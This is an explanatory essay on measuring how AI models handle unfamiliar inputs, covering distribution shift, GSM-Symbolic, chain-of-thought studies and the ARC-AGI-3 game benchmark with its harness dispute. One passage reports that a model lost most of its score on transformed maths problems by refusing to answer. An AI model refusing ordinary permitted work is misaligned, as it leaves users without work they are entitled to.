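Luck can also distort a comparison between an AI and the best human performer. If 100 people take a test of 20 tasks, and each has exactly a 70% chance on each task, the top scorer will get at least 19 right, or 95%, more than half the time. An AI that could solve 90% of such tasks would then seem worse than the best human, even though nobody's true success rate was above 70%. Testing the top scorers again on new tasks would show how much of their lead was skill.

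In the gorilla experiment, whether an AI does better than people depends on which people it is compared with. An AI that noticed the gorilla half the time would do better than the typical radiologist, who missed it. It would also do better than a panel of three radiologists if each had an independent 17% chance of noticing the gorilla, because at least one of them would notice it only about 42% of the time. It would do worse than the four radiologists who did notice it, but a single trial can't show whether those four were more observant or just lucky.

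Someone who reads that an AI has beaten the "human baseline" therefore needs to know who the humans were and what they had to do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. It also asks what resources the people could use and how their test differed from the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading models with the standard and found that they differed noticeably from what the standard asks for.

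Even a large sample can mislead if readers don't know these details. In the hardest version of Dubey and colleagues' game, so many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment for finishing from $1 to $2.25. An average of 20 minutes among people who finished probably makes the game look easier than it was for everyone who started. An AI that took 25 minutes but never gave up would be slower than that average but might finish more often than people do.

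## How is performance outside the training data measured?

The pilots in Landman and colleagues' experiment flew the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and the difference between the two results showed roughly how much surprise worsened their performance. Researchers test AI models in much the same way, by comparing a model's score on cases like the ones it learned from with its score on cases that differ in some way.

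### When the inputs change and when the rule does

In machine learning, x usually stands for an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, and y for the right output, such as what the sign means. A joint distribution, P(x, y), gives the probability of each combination of the two. Distribution shift means that the training data and the cases a model meets later come from different joint distributions:

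P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y).

Any joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

P(x) describes how often each input occurs. P(y | x) gives the probability of each output for a given input, so it is roughly the rule connecting inputs to outputs. Either factor can change. If snow half covers the road signs, the inputs look different, but a stop sign still means stop. Researchers call this "covariate shift". If a British driver goes to France, a sign that reads "50" looks much the same as at home but means 50 km/h instead of 50 mph. Researchers call this "concept shift". The French sign may be harder for a model to handle, because a model that only checks for unusual inputs won't detect the change.

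A change in the inputs can do a lot of damage even if the rule stays the same. Suppose a self-driving van misjudges 1% of tarmac roads and 50% of sandy ones, and that 1% of the roads in its training data are sandy. Its error rate on similar roads is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 1.5%.

On a coast where 30% of the roads are sandy, it is

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 50% = 15.7%.

The van is no worse at judging sand than it was before. The original test contained so little sand that the weakness barely affected the score.

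### From a drop in accuracy to effective robustness

The classic shift tests use ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Researchers train a model on most of them and test it on the rest, which come from the same sources. Without training the model further, they then test it on a separately collected set of photographs and report how far its accuracy drops. ImageNetV2 (2019) repeated the original collection process as closely as possible with new photographs, and models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points. Models lost 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet (2019), which shows household objects at odd angles and in odd places, such as a chair lying on its side.

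A drop in accuracy on new photographs counts against a model only if the photographs aren't also harder for people. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people were about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original test. In this direct comparison, which involved only a small change, people did better than the image models of the time.

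Comparing models with each other is less simple. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the shifted test, but it lost 14 points and the other lost only 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they plotted the two scores of 78 standard models and fitted a line through them. The line gives β, the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the difference between its actual and expected scores:

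ρ = (accuracy on shifted data) − β(accuracy on ordinary data).

Suppose that standard models with 80% on the ordinary test usually get 68% on the shifted one, and that those with 90% usually get 80%. The model that went from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = +7 points, and the other has 76 − 80 = −4. The second model scored higher on the shifted test because it is a better classifier in general, but it did worse there than standard models with the same ordinary accuracy usually do.

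Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. A model's accuracy on the standard test predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and most techniques meant to make models robust didn't raise accuracy above what was predicted. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several of the natural shifts, and it didn't help reliably. A model trained on 11,000 categories of image exceeded its predicted accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, while one trained on 300 million images fell slightly below its predicted accuracy.

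A positive score also doesn't always mean that a model performs better. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to an image's pixels scored an average of 6.7 points higher than the line predicted. But among models of the common ResNet-50 design, the specially trained versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary version. They had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the line predicted very low accuracy for them on the video test.

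Many researchers had measured robustness by adding noise, blur or artificial fog to existing photographs. Taori and colleagues also found that a model's success with these artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of its success with natural ones.

In 2021, a collection of ten datasets called WILDS was released to test models on shifts that occur in real use. The datasets include tissue slides from hospitals that supplied no training data, wildlife photographs from new camera sites, and satellite images from later years. Models trained in the ordinary way again did much worse on the new hospitals and places. The same year, OpenAI released CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet instead of from ImageNet's labels. OpenAI reported that CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on its natural variants by up to 75%.

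CLIP may have learned a more general idea of what a chair is, or it may have seen many chairs lying on their sides during training. In later experiments, researchers attributed most of its robustness to the variety of its training images, which is consistent with either explanation. Once a model has been trained on much of the internet, a test set of unusual photographs may no longer be outside its training data.

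### Altering familiar problems

This difficulty is much worse with language models. A shift test requires some idea of what P_train is, but the developers of leading models don't publish their training data, which would be too large for anyone to read anyway. If a model answers a strange question correctly, it may have worked out the answer, or the question may have been in its training data. Chollet's distinction between local and broad generalisation is hard to apply when nobody outside the company knows which cases the training data covers.

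Researchers take problems that are almost certainly in models' training data and change them so that the memorized answer is wrong but the same method still works. A model that has learned the method should do about as well on the changed problems as on the originals, while one that relies on memorized answers should do worse.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to 11 tasks, including adding two-digit numbers in base 9. Base 9 has no digit 9, so "10" stands for nine. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses the sum 27 + 62, which is 89 in ordinary arithmetic. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100.

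When told to think step by step, OpenAI's GPT-4 got 98.2% of 1,000 sums right in base 10 but 38.6% in base 9. To check whether it had understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked it which number comes after a given number in base 9, and it got 90% right. They also had GPT-4 judge whether the opening moves of a chess game were legal. Its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped starting places, where guessing would have scored 50%, although it always correctly identified where the swapped pieces stood.

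GPT-4 wasn't only repeating memorized answers, though. After 16 worked examples, its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, so accuracy seems to increase with familiarity. Models that did well on the ordinary version of a task also tended to do well on the altered one, much as image models' accuracy on ordinary test images predicted their accuracy on shifted ones.

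Some of the drop may have causes other than memorisation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 could be harder in itself, since its sums have more digits on average. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) raises a similar objection to tests of letter analogies in a shuffled alphabet. A model has to count along a list to find the letter two places after another in an unfamiliar order, and the paper attributes the failures to trouble with counting rather than analogies.

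The comparison with people is also missing. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do worse on unfamiliar versions at first but could manage them with enough time, which is plausible for someone who understands number bases. But many adults would probably get fewer than 38.6% of the base-9 sums right on their first attempt, much as Dubey and colleagues struggled with an altered version of their own game.

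The method has a larger gap as a test of reacting to the unexpected, because the prompt states exactly what has changed. *Executable Counterfactuals* makes the related criticism that Wu and colleagues' tasks never require a model to infer a hidden fact. Suppose a shop sells mugs for £3 each and adds a fixed delivery charge without disclosing it. Somebody paid £17 for four mugs. How much would six have cost? To answer £23, you first have to work out that delivery costs £5, a step that resembles diagnosis. GPT-4o scored 68.6% on school-level maths problems that required this kind of inference, compared with 93.1% on problems that didn't.

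### New names, new numbers and some small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, made smaller alterations. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths questions, and turned each into a template whose names and numbers could vary. They generated 50 versions from each template, for a total of 5,000 problems that needed the same steps as the originals. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant detail.

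| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one problem with an irrelevant detail, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Putting eight solved versions of the same problem before the question helped some models a good deal but didn't reliably prevent such mistakes.

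Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models don't reason logically but imitate steps from their training data. The results with new names and numbers are weak support for this. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, which is hard to explain if it had memorised the answers. Many of the other drops could be chance. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argue for stricter statistics, with a recent paper as their case study. A rough calculation shows the problem. GPT-4o-mini scored 95% on the 100 original problems and 91.7% on the new versions. If its true success rate was 91.7% all along, the standard error of a score on 100 problems is

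√(0.917 × 0.083 / 100) ≈ 2.8 points,

so a score of 95% would be only about 1.2 standard errors too high, which happens often. Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree with their critics' assumptions but accept that, under those assumptions, their results aren't statistically significant.

The fall from 95% to 63% when a problem includes an irrelevant detail is too large to be chance, but it may not be entirely a failure of logic. School problems rarely mention anything that doesn't matter, so a pupil might assume the small kiwis are there for a reason and subtract them. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they wouldn't expect the scores of a schoolchild who understood the maths to vary so much when only the names change, but they give no results from schoolchildren. Whatever the cause, the models failed at a small instance of the relevance problem.

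### Is step-by-step reasoning a mirage?

Researchers can get round the problem of secret training data by training the models themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They built an artificial setting with only strings of letters and a few operations on them. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The models learned from examples that showed a string, the operations to perform, the intermediate result and the final answer.

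The models' responses were correct 100% of the time when the test used combinations of operations from the training data. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on three combinations (replacing twice, replacing then moving, and moving then replacing) and tested them on the remaining one, moving twice. Only 0.01% of the full responses were correct, although both operations had appeared many times in training. A model trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

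The models sometimes wrote correct steps but gave a wrong answer, or the reverse. In the test of moving twice, their steps were correct but almost all of their answers were wrong. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to replace and then move, and asked it to move and then replace, every answer was correct but every set of steps was wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could follow its old routine and still reach the right answer. Fluent working is therefore poor evidence that a model has followed the steps it describes, and a correct answer isn't much better evidence.

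Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training data. Their experiments support this for models trained only on a few operations on letters. A large language model was trained on text in which people combine thousands of operations in many ways, and it might have learned from this that known steps can be combined in new ways. The team found a similar pattern after giving two larger public models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, extra training on the letter tasks. But such narrow training may itself teach a model to stick to a routine. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their letter strings may not capture the richness of ordinary language, and that they can't measure how far a question is from a commercial model's undisclosed training data.

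The failures were also easy to repair. A model quickly learned a new combination when unseen examples equal to about 0.015% of the data were added. If that is a share of all 456,976 possible four-letter strings, it is about 70 examples. Zhao and colleagues see this as further evidence that models depend on similar cases in their training. It also means that a model that can learn from experience might soon handle cases it failed at first.

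They support their case with a theorem. It measures the distance between two distributions, Δ, as the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. For errors counted as right or wrong, it states that

test error ≤ training error + 2Δ + a small term for the size of the sample.

In the van example, sandy roads make up 1% of the training roads and 30% of the roads on the coast. If the roads are otherwise alike, Δ is 0.29. The theorem then allows an error rate of up to about 1.5% + 58% = 59.5%, while the actual rate was 15.7%. Because the theorem sets a ceiling on the error, it can guarantee good performance when two distributions are close, but it can't show that a model will fail when they are far apart.

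### What the 2026 models get wrong

The best models have changed a great deal since the 2024 results on school maths, which many people still cite, as the LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* points out. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to the text of problems from the AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models with public parameters fell much further, and some scored zero on certain transformations.

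Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. A refusal lowers the score as much as a wrong answer, although the two would have very different consequences in a van on the edge of a mudflat. It is also unclear whether the model could have solved the problems it refused. These transformations are artificial, like blur added to a photograph, so a small drop may not predict how well a model handles changes that arise naturally.

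New names and numbers still lower small models' scores. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters all did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the original GSM8K. A new training method raised the GSM-Symbolic score of one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, from 52.9% to 79.6%, compared with 70.7% for conventional training on worked solutions. The paper promotes that method, so the size of the improvement needs independent confirmation.

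Leading models would probably now score higher than GPT-4's 38.6% in base 9. They solve nearly all AIME problems, and the first problem of the 2025 AIME is to find every base above 9 in which the number written "17" divides the number written "97". This is only indirect evidence, because a model may have seen that problem or its solution in training.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, each at several levels of intensity. The stronger models mostly coped with changes to format and wording. They did badly on questions they should have declined to answer, and worst on those with an impossible premise. For example, a model might be asked how many parcels a driver has left after setting out with five, collecting none on the way and delivering eight. It should point out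 that this can't have happened.

The impossible premise is the alteration most like an unexpected development, because nothing in the prompt points it out. A model that subtracts eight from five and reports the result has missed the problem, just like an agent that reports saving a file to a read-only folder. People miss false premises too. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah.

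## What do the ARC-AGI tests show about learning unfamiliar tasks?

A school problem is still mostly familiar when its names and numbers change. The ARC-AGI tests grew out of François Chollet's idea of measuring how efficiently a system learns tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. The third version is a set of video games without instructions, and every leading model failed it in March 2026. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how much the model was allowed to remember.

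### Learning efficiency instead of skill

In his 2019 paper, Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy skill. They can write rules for the task into a program, or let it practise for far longer than any person could. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already knows and how much experience it gets. Without several refinements, his measure for a single task has the form

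efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already practised. The full formula averages over many tasks and defines each quantity in terms of the lengths of computer programs. Nobody can calculate those lengths exactly, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring them.

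Suppose two self-driving vans are equally skilled at judging wet sand, but one learned from 20 hours of beach driving and the other from 20,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first van learned far more efficiently. The comparison would be unfair if engineers had loaded a map of firm ground into the first van beforehand.

ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, bases its definition of AGI on this idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version of the tests, defines an AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

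The tests are designed to control each part of the formula. They limit prior knowledge to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things pursue goals. They limit experience by giving only a few examples or a first attempt. ARC Prize also keeps the official scoring tasks private so that developers can't prepare their models for them.

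### From grid puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) are sets of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025).

In an invented puzzle of this kind, the first example shows three hollow blue rectangles, then the same three with the largest filled in red. The second example shows two rectangles in different places, and again the larger one turns red. The first example would also fit a rule that the leftmost rectangle turns red, but the second rules that out. The test grid has four rectangles. In both examples the largest rectangle is also the tallest, but in the test grid the tallest is narrow and has a smaller area than another, so the examples don't settle which of the two to fill.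 ARC-AGI-2 allows two attempts, partly because some real puzzles are ambiguous like this.

The first programs to make progress on these puzzles did not learn the way people do. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Ordinary language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1, and scores rose quickly only after developers built models that reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take more steps and are harder to solve by trying every combination. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025, and Google's Gemini Deep Think later reached 85%. ARC Prize suspects that training on similar puzzles explains part of the improvement on both tests.

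A grid puzzle provides all the evidence at the start and specifies the kind of answer needed, but someone who finds a bridge closed usually has to find out more. ARC-AGI-3 therefore uses games in which players must discover the controls, the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also expresses the hope that counting players' moves will allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

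In one of the games, code-named ls20, the player sees a coloured maze with a small block in it and a symbol in the corner of the screen. Pressing a key moves the block one step, and each move shortens a bar at the edge. A door in the maze displays the same symbol turned a different way, and the block can't enter the door until the two symbols match. Touching a certain square elsewhere in the maze with the block rotates the corner symbol. The level ends when the block enters the door. A player who runs out of moves loses one of three lives.

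Nobody tells the player any of this. The instructions for AI models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The player has to experiment, guess that the symbols should match, and plan a route that uses few moves. The first level is a tutorial, and random key presses win it about once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new complications. Of the 13 people who tried ls20 in ARC Prize's tests, six finished all seven levels.

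There are 135 games. ARC Prize has published 25 of them, which contain 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026). Another 55 are "semi-private", meaning that ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of a leak. It keeps the last 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics.

### Counting moves

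ARC-AGI-3 scores a player by the number of actions it takes to finish each level. If the human reference is h actions and the AI takes a, the score for the level is

(h / a)².

If the reference is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)² = 25%. One that takes 100 would score 1% by the formula. Squaring penalises a system that finds the answer only after trying everything. In practice, ARC Prize stops official runs at five times the human median to save money, so an AI that needed 100 actions would score zero on that level.

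Later levels count for more. In ls20, the weights rise from 1 for level 1 to 7 for level 7, for a total of 28. An AI that finished the first four levels as efficiently as the reference and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/28 ≈ 36%. If it took twice as many actions on each of those levels, it would score only about 9%, despite finishing more than half the levels.

At first, the reference for each level was the second-best of about ten people, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize replaced the second-best person with the median and raised the cap on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It had found that an unlucky early choice could prevent a player from matching an exceptionally fast person, and that someone who easily beat the reference on every level but one couldn't score 100% for the game.

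A level can now score up to 115%, so a strong level can make up for a weak one in the same game, but no game can score more than 100% overall. The 115% limit comes from the paper's text, but its printed formula, min(1.15, h/a)², would allow about 132% for a level.

The "median" person also performs better than the name suggests, because the calculation excludes everyone who gave up or got stuck. *VISTA* (2026) explains that the reference is the upper median among the people who completed the level. Only two of 12 people completed the last level of a game called sp80, so the reference for that level is the slower of the two.

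### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game finished it, working separately. The designers tested 414 candidate games and sent a game back to its developers if fewer than two people could finish it, so the 100% figure follows from how they chose the games.

A game can meet this requirement even if very few people can finish it. If only 10% of people could, a panel of ten would still include at least two successes with probability

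1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games, which are the easier ones. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. Across all the public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

People could probably do better than 42% if they had more reason to persist. They received a fixed fee of $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, so moving on from a hard game could pay better than struggling with it. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although people had at least 20 minutes. The foundation left out sessions in which people rushed through many games with little effort, but others may have given up early too.

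The human figures for the earlier tests have the same problem. The average person scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, even though at least two people had solved each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the average at 53% or lower for the 120 puzzles used to score commercial models. The test's technical paper gives 75%, which the post argues mostly reflects easier training puzzles. For ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, the 98% on the leaderboard was one person's score on all 100 private puzzles.

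When ARC-AGI-3 came out, many people compared two different quantities. The human score of "100%" was the share of games that at least two people could finish, while the models' "under 1%" was a squared measure of efficiency. The forum user momom2 accused ARC Prize of choosing its measures to guarantee a high human score and punish anything below it. That accusation is too harsh, because no way of averaging the scores would have made the March models look competent. But the comparison did exaggerate how well a typical person plays.

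OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the efficiency rule. OpenAI stood to benefit from a low human figure, but it used ARC Prize's published recordings, so other researchers can check the estimate. For judging whether an AI does "as well as people do", 48% is a better standard than 100%.

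### From under 1% to 99.9%

These are the main official results on the semi-private games.

| 2026 | Model | What the model could carry forward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | Its visible replies | 0.4% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Its visible replies | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Its visible replies | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | ARC Prize's official setup | 30.2% |
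| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Notes it chose to keep | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Its private reasoning, with summaries of older material | 99.9% |

The March scores come from the April version of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* earlier reported 0.37% for Gemini and 0.25% for Opus 4.6 under the original scoring rule.

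OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi described in December as the latest frontier model (*AI #197*). A test on which its predecessor scored 99.9% can't show much improvement. When ARC Prize published Astra's results on 3 September, it was still deciding what its next benchmarks should measure. It mentioned open-ended innovation and self-improving AI systems as possible subjects, but it hadn't released a fourth version of ARC-AGI.

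### The dispute over memory

Astra has two scores because of a disagreement about harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. A harness controls what information the model receives, what is kept from earlier steps, and what actions the model can take. Even a test described as having no harness needs a program to send the model each new screen and return its answer to the game.

ARC Prize wanted that program, the harness, to be as plain as possible because it feared that people would design clever harnesses for the games and the scores would then measure the designers' intelligence. It had asked researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, and then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on another, bp35.

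The paper concludes that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games. But tr87 isn't on its list of the three games the researchers had worked with. If the list is right, the harness's success carried over to at least one new game, and its benefits were uneven.

OpenAI objected on 29 July that the plain setup had made its models lose their earlier reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it answers, but the official harness deleted this reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them. A person in the same position would have to work out the game again before each move.

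The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. Each screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 screens. Level 6 of one game takes people about 50 actions, so the model could lose its first observations of a level before finishing it.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises older material instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text, partly because it no longer had to work out the game again every turn.

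The news site The Decoder covered this under the headline *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The comparison is unsound because GPT-5.6 Sol's new score is from the public games, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder semi-private ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio applied with the new settings, it would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, less than Opus 5. That is only a rough guess, but the public score alone doesn't justify OpenAI's claim to the lead.

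Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he still wanted to exclude harnesses designed for the benchmark, but would allow general settings that any customer can use. He agreed that different settings for different companies would make comparisons less equal, but thought this was acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

In September, ARC Prize published results for both kinds of setup. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form outsiders can't read, and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

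Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of thinking. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 98.4% at medium effort, and more effort barely changed the result. On the Standard harness, medium effort also cost more than maximum effort, about $48,000 compared with $26,000, because Astra took more moves and so had to run more often.

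The Standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, since each gets the same limited help. It also shows how well a model writes notes for itself, which matters in any job too long for it to remember in full. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer would get and to the conditions under which people played, since they could remember their earlier moves. The 99.9% figure is more relevant for judging whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game as well as a person, as long as the system can use the same memory in its actual work.

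### Numbers instead of pictures

People saw each screen as a coloured picture, while the models in OpenAI's experiments received it as text. ARC Prize says that people and AI systems received identical information, which is true in one sense, but a person would probably play much worse if they had to find a maze in a table of 4,096 numbers.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the text format wasn't what held the models back, because Opus 4.6 could play at least one game very well through the same format once it had the Duke harness. But that harness let the model run its own programs on past screens, which may have made the screens easier to interpret. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) takes the opposite view, that perception rather than planning is the limiting factor.

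A harness built for the public ARC-AGI games lets a model write search programs and carry out many moves at once. In one run, the model finished 143 of the 183 levels and scored 59.4%. On the levels it finished, it typically used 77% as many actions as the human reference. This is consistent with the model planning well once it understood a scene, but it doesn't show whether the model misread the other 40 levels or misunderstood their rules. The score isn't comparable with the official ones because the harness was built for these games.

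The March scores were therefore weak evidence about how well models could learn. They reflected a poor memory and an awkward view of the screen as well as difficulty in working out a game. *ARC-AGI-3* attributed the gap to weaknesses in exploring, revising hypotheses, planning and reasoning. Some of those weaknesses were surely real, since Astra did far better than earlier models even on the Standard harness.

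### Has Astra overtaken people?

Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. That median includes only people who finished the level, so the result is stronger than beating the typical person who tried. Astra's lower score of 62.7%, on harder games, is still above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester.

However, counting actions favours a system that thinks a lot before it moves. An AI can use any amount of computation between two key presses without lowering its score. People could stop and think too, but they had a time limit, and pressing a key to see what happens is often their quickest way to learn. They also earned $5 for finishing a game and nothing extra for finishing it in fewer moves. Some would probably have used fewer if ARC Prize had paid them to. The models weren't told how they would be scored either, so neither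 group was trying to minimise its moves for a reward.

People were still several times cheaper than the AI, even allowing for their many failures. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. Participants tried about nine games in a session, so their fee came to roughly $14 a game, plus $5 if they finished. Chollet's formula doesn't include money or electricity, and these prices can fall quickly, but they matter to a company choosing between a person and an AI.

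Action counts also give little information about how someone learned. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collected human data for a comparison by asking people to think aloud while they played. The dataset contains 144 successful games from 64 people, with 136,876 actions, or about 950 per game. Because it includes only successes, it is more useful for studying how people solve a game than why they give up.

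On this evidence, the best AI system, Astra, now learns small, self-contained games in as few moves as most people, or fewer. Outsiders can't tell how many similar games Astra trained on, so its lead over people may come partly from having had more practice.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

In spring 2026, Chollet said a rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The rise came within months. ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but didn't claim that Astra was AGI, and said it had made clear at launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

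This is consistent with ARC Prize's earlier claim that the gap between people and models in its human data proved AGI hadn't arrived, though it may look like moving the goalposts. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can. One skill that people can learn and a system can't is therefore enough to show that the system isn't AGI, while success at 55 games can't show that it would learn everything else. The drawback is that no finite test could confirm that a system meets the definition, and ARC Prize's paper describes the gap it measures as a moving target.

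ARC Prize's other reason is that the games have features that are rare outside games: fixed rules, actions that always have the same result in the same situation, and a definite way to win each level.

The designers also deliberately left out language and cultural symbols. This makes the test fairer to people from different backgrounds, but it excludes most common sense. A player never has to read a warning sign or know that tides come in, and there are no other people to ask, persuade or avoid hurting.

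The game has no time pressure either. The screen changes only after the player acts, so a model can think for an hour, whereas the sea at the Broomway keeps rising while the driver thinks. Mistakes also have little consequence, because players can restart a level and some games have an undo key. Those features are sensible in a test of learning, but they reward experiments that would be reckless with a van, such as driving onto the sand to see what happens.

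Every game also has a solution that at least two people have found, so a player who is stuck knows that persistence can lead to a solution. No level of ARC-AGI-3 rewards a player for deciding not to finish, which is what the Essex driver probably should have done.

Players know from the first screen that the game is unfamiliar, so they have no old plan to abandon and no reason to trust old habits. The test therefore measures how well they investigate something strange, but not whether they would notice a change in something familiar.

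## What happens when a familiar environment changes during a task?

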